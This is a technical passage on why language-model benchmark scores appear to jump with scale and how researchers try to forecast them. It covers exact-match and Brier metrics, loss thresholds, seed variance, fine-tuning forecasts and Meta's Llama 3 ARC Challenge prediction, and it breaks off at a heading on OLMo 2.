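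The chance of an error also varies from digit to digit. The sum 445 + 554 is 999, but 446 + 554 is 1,000, so a model writing from left to right has to take the last column into account before it writes the first digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes tests of how well models represent the digits of a sum internally. The models did well when looking one column ahead was enough to determine the carry, but struggled otherwise.

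Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested independence more directly by giving models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asking for only the sum. Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a close-carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, which can spoil the entire answer.

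Close-carry errors were roughly independent. For problems with exactly 15 close carries, Bie and colleagues counted how many carries each model got right before its first mistake, and compared the counts with what independent errors would produce. The two distributions were often similar, although several models made fewer mistakes at the last carry than expected. The comparison tests where errors fall but not how well the formula predicts the overall success rate, because Bie and colleagues set the error rate to match that success rate.

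These results make a version of p^L in which L counts risky steps more plausible than one in which it counts tokens. Only about a fifth of the columns in a random sum involve a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. Misalignment errors fit neither version, since one slip makes many digits wrong at once. Length is also an unreliable guide to difficulty, since GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. This is probably because its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three and leaves a shorter group at the end of other numbers.

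### When only the whole answer is useful

Partial credit also changes what the test measures. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An output of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the sum can't use that answer, just as they couldn't use a program that almost runs. For such a user, the rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition is a real change in what the model can do, regardless of how its token error rate changed beforehand.

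Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want from the model. They advise forecasters to prefer continuous metrics, or to collect enough test data to measure very low scores if they need exact match. A forecaster can also fit the continuous metric and then convert the result into the score that users care about, but the conversion has to be right, including its assumptions about how errors cluster.

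### Smooth is not the same as forecastable

Smoothness and predictability are different properties, though descriptions of this work often treat them as one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes loss and token probability as following a "smooth, predictable power law" beneath the jumps. Researchers can check whether a curve is smooth after they have trained all the models, but they have to forecast when a score will rise before the large model exists. Schaeffer and colleagues made no such forecast. Wei and colleagues knew that the loss was improving on their six tasks while the scores were flat, and still found no way to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

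Even if exact-match accuracy were exactly p^L, small errors in the loss curve would greatly change when a model is predicted to reach a given score. A model that starts at p = 0.5 on ten-token answers needs p = 0.933 to get half of them right, which means reducing its loss per token to a tenth of the original. That takes about 2,200 times the compute if the scaling exponent is 0.30, about 720 times if it is 0.35, and 10,000 times if it is 0.25. If the loss also has a floor of 0.03 per token, exact match will never go above 74%.

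Forecasting becomes much easier once the score has started to rise. On three-digit addition, two smaller GPT-3 models scored 1% and 8%, and the model with 175 billion parameters scored 80%. Extending a power law in model size through the negative logs of the two smaller models' scores (4.6 and 2.5) gives a forecast of about 72% for the largest model. A straight line through the raw scores, plotted against the log of model size, gives about 32%. This calculation was made in hindsight and is sensitive to rounding. If the 1% was really 0.5% or 1.5%, the power-law forecast would be 81% or 63%.

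Exact match seems to explain only part of the jump in these scores. Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the negative log of the score fell by a factor of 11. The answer's length cancels out of this ratio, so under the p^L model the loss per token on these sums also fell by a factor of 11. Training compute rose about 13-fold, which at the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found would lower the loss on ordinary text by only 12%. Some of the difference may come from how the model picks its answer, since if it always writes its most probable token, the right digit only has to be more probable than any other token. But the model also seems to have improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general, and a forecast based on general loss alone would have missed this.

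The date also depends on how developers train their models. Wei and colleagues report that a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, even though PaLM had used less training compute. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

A flat score can also mislead people about what would raise it. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

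## Jumps that remain under a continuous metric

On some benchmarks, scores still jump when researchers rescore the same models with a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain those jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which such scores start to rise. They compared models by pretraining loss, the loss on the training text, whereas earlier work had mostly used size or compute.

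They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, including trivia and questions about a given article, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

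Models of different sizes got about the same score at the same loss, but their scores formed separate curves on most of the benchmarks when plotted against compute. This makes sense because models trained with the same compute can end up with different losses, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. Wei and colleagues had already plotted MMLU scores against perplexity for those two models, but Du and colleagues had many more data points near the point where scores start to rise.

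A loss threshold also explains why earlier researchers saw thresholds in model size. When the amount of data is fixed, the loss follows L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ a fitted constant. The loss reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀(η − E)^(−1/α)

Smaller models stay at chance even though their loss is improving smoothly.

### Accuracy, probability and the Brier score

Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval results with two continuous metrics. One was the probability the model gives the right option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores

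(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

A model that is always certain of option A does worse than one that gives all four options equal probability. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. Switching to equal probabilities would halve its Brier score to 0.75 without any knowledge of the questions. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the chance level. Before the loss reached 2.2, their models' Brier scores improved towards that level but not past it. All three metrics moved past chance at about the same loss.

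Accuracy and the probability of the right option were also at chance here. A Brier score above 0.75 would not prove ignorance by itself, since a model that is always certain and right half the time scores 1.0. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps under both accuracy and a log-probability metric. It tested OpenLLaMA, an openly released series of models, on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

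This conflicts with the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that jumps on some BIG-bench tasks disappear under a Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that much of that smooth improvement may have happened while the models were still doing worse than chance. By their calculation, only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks concerned. Du and colleagues had to assume how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score, so this reply is less secure than the results from their own models.

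The continuous metrics also covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K, a model gets credit for a correct final answer after several steps of reasoning, so the scoring rule may still account for much of the delay there.

### What sets the threshold

The value 2.2 applies to one training corpus and one tokenizer. The agreement between benchmarks may also be particular to Du and colleagues' models. In Snell and colleagues' fits to OpenLLaMA, GSM8K rose above chance at a loss of 1.98 and MMLU at 1.81. They also compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different data, measuring the loss of both on the same web text. MMLU rose above chance at 2.23 in one version and 2.32 in the other. The versions used different tokenizers, which may explain part of the gap.

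*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives stronger evidence that training data matters. The researchers tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model by training it further on examples of the task. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, and many older models that had scored at chance now scored well above it. With more fine-tuning, the jumps gradually disappeared.

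The models probably learned, in part, how to answer multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when evaluators compared the probabilities of the written-out answers. They did much better when they had to pick from a list of options, as in MMLU. A continuous metric cannot separate this skill from knowledge of the subject, because the probability of the right letter depends on both.

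The mix of questions can also create a threshold. Zhao, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes how an average can stay flat while easy questions get worse and hard ones get better. Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy and half are hard, with tempting wrong answers:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
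| 3 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 45% | 35% | 40% |

The first three models appear to be guessing when judged by their whole-test scores. Averaging a continuous metric over all questions could hide the changes in the same way. According to Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo (2024) fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions and forecast jumps better than a standard S-shaped curve did on MMLU and two other benchmarks. However, Wu and Lo used existing results to define the difficulty groups and thresholds, so it is unclear how well their method would work on a new task.

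This kind of cancellation cannot explain the flat stretch on GSM8K, because scores there are near zero, so performance on easy problems has no room to get worse. On MMLU, the cancellation would have to end at the same loss in models of three sizes. That could happen if loss also determines performance on the easy and hard questions separately. Du and colleagues plot only whole-benchmark scores, which don't show whether cancellation occurs on MMLU.

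Even without cancellation, question difficulty affects when a score starts to rise. Du and colleagues suspect this is why MMLU stayed flat while RACE, another multiple-choice exam benchmark, improved from the beginning. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 benchmarks and found that some benchmarks have no questions in large parts of the difficulty range. They prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, its score may not change, however often evaluators repeat the test. A benchmark with few easy questions and many harder ones of similar difficulty could therefore show a plateau and then a steep rise, even if the model's ability grew steadily.

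### The same model trained many times

Du and colleagues trained each of their three main models once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they let the models write the answer backwards and gave them markers for the position of each digit.

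At many sizes, the 200 runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that mostly succeeded. This is probably because several procedures fit the training examples, but only some work on longer numbers. On a similar counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all failed on longer sequences.

The competing rules are easier to see in an experiment on English grammar, in which models learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog that can't swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, "will", while a simpler rule moves the first one, "can't". The training questions fitted both rules, but the test used only sentences for which the rules give different answers. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned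 the simpler rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

On the addition task, the share of runs that scored above 20% grew gradually with model size, as did the average score of those runs. The most common result jumped from near zero to a high score once successful runs outnumbered failures. The distribution itself changed suddenly only once, when models went from two layers to three and successful runs first appeared. The ability seems to require a minimum size, but that size was smaller than the one at which most runs succeeded.

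Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match was creating the clusters. They took the highest loss on any token of each correct answer and averaged it over the test sums. This measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities. It also reflects the token the model predicts worst, which an average over all the tokens would hide when most digits are easy. The runs still formed two clusters by this measure.

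They repeated the check on Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, the scores from 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

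The distribution of the smaller model's loss on the MMLU answers also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), although its ordinary training loss had only one. Two models with similar overall loss can therefore differ in what they can do near a take-off, which limits how precisely a loss threshold can predict the result of a single run. However, the scores near zero came from models that failed to produce a valid option, so this experiment mostly measures whether models learned the answer format.

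### What a forecaster sees with one run per scale

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes. A run either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores 2%, and the chance of success rises with size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% |

The average score rises smoothly, but a developer with only one run per size doesn't see the average. They have a 72% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 2% to 90%, at any size from the second to the fifth. They also have a 27% chance of seeing the score fall at least once from one size to the next, which they might blame on a change in the data or a faulty training run.

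There is a 38% chance that the first three models all fail. The forecaster then has three identical low scores, although the next model has an 80% chance of success. Small models are practical to train repeatedly, which would let the forecaster fit the success rate and the score of successful runs separately. A better than 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 runs at the first size and 14 at the second. The large model will still be trained only once, so its forecast should give a probability of success and a score if it succeeds.

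### From small tasks to large models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer evidence from ordinary pretraining in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, since two clusters in a toy addition task do not show that a large language model's MMLU score depends on luck. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. They looked for the checkpoint at which a model first ranked the correct token highest on a single prompt, such as a sequence to be continued by copying an earlier part.

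The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds, and some small models never jumped. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and on the copying task all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and above. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump did not depend on a pass/fail threshold.

The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the improvement.

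These results extend the seed effect to real language models, but only to small ones and single prompts. A benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of items. If each item became solvable at its own random moment, the average would rise gradually and differ little between seeds. A whole benchmark can jump only if many items depend on the same missing skill. Reading lettered options is a plausible example.

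Du and colleagues' results suggest that luck matters less for broad benchmarks in larger models. Their three models began to score above chance on MMLU at similar losses, which would be unlikely if that point varied greatly from run to run. But three runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure. The small experiments are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they happen in models with billions of parameters.

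### Forecasting the take-off by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when scores would rise above chance using only models that still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning makes this rise happen at a higher loss, and so in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples shift it further. A forecaster can therefore fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, find the loss at which scores rise above chance for each amount, and extrapolate back to almost no data, which roughly matches an ordinary model that sees only a few solved examples in its prompt.

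They describe a score with a flat line that bends upwards once the loss L falls below a value E:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the take-off, and A is the slope after it. The bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants, and C is unrelated to compute. For the forecast, D is the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose the take-off comes at a loss of 2.4 with 8,000 examples, 2.3 with 2,000 and 2.2 with 500. Each fourfold cut in data lowers the take-off loss by 0.1, which corresponds to α = 1. Going from 500 examples to a five-example prompt is a hundredfold cut, so the forecast take-off is at a loss of about 1.87.

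Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, all of which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning. They then compared the forecasts with the take-offs they found using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks, including CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. To see how early they could have made a forecast, they refitted the law without the latest checkpoints. The last column gives the compute of the earliest model past the take-off, divided by the most compute used by any model in the earliest successful fit.

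| Benchmark | Forecast take-off loss | Actual take-off loss | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.86 | 1.81 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 2.01 | 1.98 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.77 | 1.83 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.9 times |

They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the actual loss, which is a generous margin over such short distances. They also fitted the loss curve of the Llama 2 models, where the 34-billion-parameter model's loss is 0.1 lower than the 13-billion-parameter model's. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used 2.6 times as much compute.

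The fits were also sensitive to which data they included. For CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint put the forecast almost 1.0 away from the true value, and the method's 90% interval did not come close to including it. Snell and colleagues had drawn two random samples of fine-tuning data at each size. Using only one of them gave a CommonsenseQA error of 1.56, while using only the other gave 0.04. A forecaster working before the large model exists could not directly tell which fit was more accurate.

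Snell and colleagues made one forecast they could not check, for APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. Using fine-tuned versions of all three, the researchers predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters if Meta kept the same training data. Their 90% interval was about 250 to 500 billion, and another way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion.

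It is also unclear why the method works. On MMLU, using fewer examples in the prompt or training a prefix hardly moved the take-off, but even a very restricted parameter update moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that more pretraining would bring about, or draws out an ability the model already has. If fine-tuning mainly teaches the answer format, success on MMLU is weak evidence that the method would work for an ability that requires many skills at once.

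The method forecasts when a score will start to rise, but was not designed to predict how high it will go. At best, it can forecast the rise from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which it occurs. OpenAI's coding forecast spanned a much larger, thousandfold gap in compute, but was limited to problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

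## Why accuracy on multiple-choice questions drifts from loss

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and CommonsenseQA can track loss poorly, even when models score well above chance. The loss on the right answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation of accuracy step by step to find where its connection with compute weakens.

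### From log probability to a mark

Evaluators often find a pretrained model's most probable option by comparing how likely the model is to continue the question with each option's full text. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that a model free to write anything may not write any of the options. Asked what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, it may favour "bathtub" when the options are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". The probabilities of the listed options can therefore add up to much less than 1.

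The calculation has four stages:

1. The log probability of the right answer's text. Its negative is the loss on that answer.
2. The probability itself, p = e^(−loss), measured against everything the model could write.
3. The right answer's share among the listed options, which is p divided by the sum of all the options' probabilities.
4. The mark, which is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

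Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but also raises the probability of one wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. The other two wrong options stay at 0.005 each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total probability of the four options | 0.04 | 0.10 |
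| Right answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Strongest wrong option's share | 25% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The loss on the right answer improves by 0.69, yet the larger model gets the item wrong.

Accuracy can also rise while loss gets worse. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional language model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Once it began to overfit, its loss on the right options rose, but its average loss on the wrong ones rose faster. Models that overfitted this way often kept improving on benchmarks, because the choice between options depends only on how their losses compare.

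The length of the options also matters. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 20-token option with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about one in a million, while a two-token option with 0.1 per token has one in a hundred. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the log probability by the option's length, which Truong and colleagues measure in characters when they calculate accuracy. In the example above, the uncorrected rule picks the short option and a per-token correction picks the long one, so the same model can get different scores from the same probabilities.

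### How closely single items follow compute

Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of openly released models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of their series were models of different sizes, and others were checkpoints from a single training run. For each item, at each stage of the calculation, they computed the correlation between training compute and the model's score across a series. Two of the three kinds of correlation they used, Spearman and Kendall, depend only on how the models rank, so converting a log probability into a probability doesn't change them.

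On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log probability of the right answer. This held in every model family. Using the right answer's share of the probability among the options instead cut that figure to about 40%. Accuracy lowered the correlations further. Most of the drop therefore comes from bringing the wrong options into the calculation, before any all-or-nothing scoring.

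The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each set of correlations in four ways, including its mean and median, and checked whether the stages came out in the expected order. They did in at least 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the kind of correlation. INCITE was a slight outlier. The researchers suspect this is because its training data contained benchmark questions. Its checkpoints also cover only about a fourfold range of compute, so a trend is harder to detect.

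Part of the last drop, from share to accuracy, comes from how Spearman correlation treats ties. Suppose the smallest of eight models gets an item wrong and the other seven get it right. The item's score tracks compute as closely as a right-or-wrong score can, but its Spearman correlation with compute is only 0.58 because seven of the eight models are tied. Ties cannot explain the fall from 90% to 40%, since both figures come from continuous quantities.

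A benchmark's overall score can be predictable even when correlations on single items are weak. If the chance of getting each of 1,000 items right rose steadily from 50% to 60% across a model family, and luck affected each item independently, the results on any one item would look almost random. The overall score would still rise smoothly, with a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts of probability between wrong options do not simply cancel out when averaged over many items. They are right that the average probability of the correct answer does not determine accuracy. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% on every item of a four-option test, accuracy is 100% when the wrong options split the rest evenly and 0% when one of them has it all. But overall accuracy could still change smoothly with scale if the split among wrong options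 also changes smoothly. Correlations for single items do not show whether this happens.

Small differences in loss are a poor guide even to average scores. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. All the versions trained on altered text had lower loss than the baseline and higher average accuracy than its 41.0%, but the version with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, small compared with the noise in individual benchmarks.

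### Why the Brier score does not restore the link

The Brier score changes smoothly, but it still drifts from loss because evaluators calculate it from the options' shares, after the step that causes most of the drop in correlation with compute. If a model doubles the probability of all four options, its loss on the right answer falls by 0.69, but the shares and the Brier score stay the same. On ARC Challenge, going from the right answer's share to the Brier score had little or no effect on the correlations with compute.

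The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. If the right answer has a 40% share, the score is 0.48 when three wrong options have 20% each and 0.72 when one has 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the right answer's share predicts the Brier score better than it predicts accuracy, though still with a lot of variation. On a four-option test, the model is always marked correct if the right answer's share is above 50% and always marked wrong if it is below 25%. Between those values, the result depends on the share of the most probable wrong option.

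This suggests one way a model could stay at chance under continuous metrics while its loss improves. It may first learn what kind of text can answer a question, which makes all the options more probable, and only later learn which option is right. The Brier scores of Du and colleagues' models were no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. These models may have gone through such a phase, but the published scores don't show whether they did.

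### Predicting the wrong options

Schaeffer and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to right and wrong answers as compute grew. On several benchmarks, the two tended to rise together, but only loosely. Among items with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

Results from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. The researchers trained models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 different datasets, then tested how well the small models predicted which datasets would be best for the largest. On five of ten benchmarks, the raw probability of the right answer was a better predictor at small scales than accuracy or metrics that penalise probability on wrong options. So was the total probability of all the options, which does not distinguish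 right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense if small models are still learning what an answer looks like. The task was only to rank datasets, though, which does not require an accurate forecast of any score.

Accuracy can also fall when the total probability of the options rises. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks and found that listing the options in the prompt greatly increased the probability the models assigned to them. But accuracy fell substantially for two models trained only to predict text, OPT 30B and a GPT-3 model called curie.

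In the version of the ARC analysis published at the ICML conference in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues say that scaling laws for wrong options "might be achievable". They did not fit one. A direct approach would be to give each option i on each item its own curve,

L_i = E_i + A_i/C^(α_i)

where L_i is the loss on that option's text. The forecast mark is 1 if the right answer has the lowest predicted loss. A test of 1,000 four-option items would need 4,000 such curves and 12,000 fitted constants, with perhaps eight models to fit them to.

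The forecasts would also have to be precise wherever two options are close. In the worked example, the larger model's losses on the right answer and the strongest wrong option differ by 0.22, so an error of 0.12 on each, in opposite directions, could change whether the model is predicted to answer correctly. The loss on a wrong option may also not follow a power law, because a tempting wrong answer could become more probable as a model learns the topic, then less probable once it learns the specific fact.

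Schaeffer and colleagues say that accuracy should be forecast item by item, because the average probability on wrong options is a poor guide to the probability on any particular one. Accuracy is the share of items on which the right answer gets a higher probability than every wrong option, so forecasting only the overall score might just require predicting how the gap between the right answer and the most probable wrong option is distributed across items. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 predicts the loss on the right answer and uses a curve to convert it into accuracy, without modeling that gap separately. The ARC analysis made no forecasts for held-back models.

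### When lower perplexity selects the less accurate model

Loss and accuracy can disagree for reasons other than the wrong options. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) starts from a task with two possible answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, the other must get 1 − p, so a lower loss on a single item always means a higher probability for the right answer and a lower one for the wrong answer. Averaged over many items, loss and accuracy can still rank models differently, because loss also depends on how confident the model is.

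Suppose a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ and is right on a fraction a of the items. Its average loss is

L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

For three such models, the formula gives:

| Accuracy | Confidence (1 − γ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 |

The model with the lowest loss, and therefore the lowest perplexity, is the least accurate of the three. The model with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6 on each mistake. It would need an accuracy of about 87% to match the loss of the model in the middle row.

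Veličković and colleagues also prove a result about copying strings of 0s and 1s. It applies to decoder-only Transformers, the usual kind of language model, that always output their most probable symbol. Their way of representing positions in the text must also meet a technical condition, which most current designs satisfy. Suppose such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that it copies wrongly, even though its loss on that string is at most a tiny amount above −ln(1 − γ). If the model is certain of every bit of the first string, its loss on these miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

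The proof changes one bit of a long string that the model copies well. One bit is such a small part of the input that changing it barely affects the model's output, so the model reproduces the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The loss stays low because it is averaged over all the bits. If a model gives 999 of the correct bits a probability of 0.999 each and the last one a probability of 0.001, its average loss is only 0.008, but the copy is wrong. The same trend appeared in a small Transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

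The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how often they come up in ordinary use. To get evidence on this, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, the correlation between log-perplexity and the model's score was −0.94, so lower perplexity went with better results. On strings of 128 bits it was +0.31, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst perplexities.

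Loss worked well for comparing checkpoints on inputs like those in training but failed on much longer ones. This result comes from one small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that a forecast based on loss is less reliable when the benchmark differs greatly from the text used to measure the loss.

### Further training and written answers

The ARC analysis covers pretrained models and tests scored by ranking options. Developers usually train a model further before release, for example on worked solutions, and many current benchmarks score answers that the model writes itself. Scoring written answers removes the comparison with wrong options, the step that most weakened the link with loss on ARC Challenge. Schaeffer and colleagues point out in their later work on mathematics problems that a pass rate is a probability that comes directly from the model's own samples. This does not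 guarantee a close link with loss. They say it is not obvious why the probability of one reference solution tracks the pass rate in their models, since a problem can have a very large number of valid solutions.

Further training seems to weaken the link between general loss and performance. *EvoLM* (2025) reports near-zero correlations between perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on several tasks, across models that had all been trained further.

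*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. Ranking the models by loss on web text gave an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy. The correlation may be weak partly because the models use different tokenizers.

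They got better results by running each model on worked solutions written by three strong models. At each token, they recorded measures such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's top predictions and how uncertain the model was. A weighted combination of 80 such measures reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights. The method needs worked solutions for the new benchmark and known scores on other benchmarks, and this test only ranked existing models. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues used such measures to forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

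## Predicting Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Apple's test models from smaller runs

A developer can forecast a planned model's benchmark score from small runs in two ways. A two-step fit predicts the model's loss and then converts it into a score, while a direct fit predicts the score from compute with one formula. The two-step fit starts with the loss, which changes smoothly, but any error in the predicted loss carries over into the score. The direct fit avoids this extra source of error, but it has to fit the score itself, which is noisier than the loss.

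### Llama 3's forecast for ARC Challenge

Meta used a two-step fit to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta first trained small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). At each budget it trained several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the best model for that budget. The forecast is for a model that is also the best for its budget.

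The first step relates compute to the loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge. Meta calls this relation linear, presumably meaning that the loss falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Such a line has no lower limit, so at large enough compute it must predict a loss that is too low.

The second step converts loss into accuracy with a logistic curve. Small models provide little data on the upper part of the curve, so Meta also included its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute. This assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both generations, even though Llama 2 had a different data mixture and tokenizer.

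The final model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run, which Meta rounds up to four orders of magnitude. That gap is nearly four times as large as the one in OpenAI's coding forecast, but only the first step had to extrapolate across all of it, because the second was also fitted to the Llama 2 models. Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it slightly underestimated the final model's performance, but doesn't give the size of the error. Meta shows the result for only one benchmark, so readers can't tell how well the method worked on others.

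### The OLMo 2 model ladder

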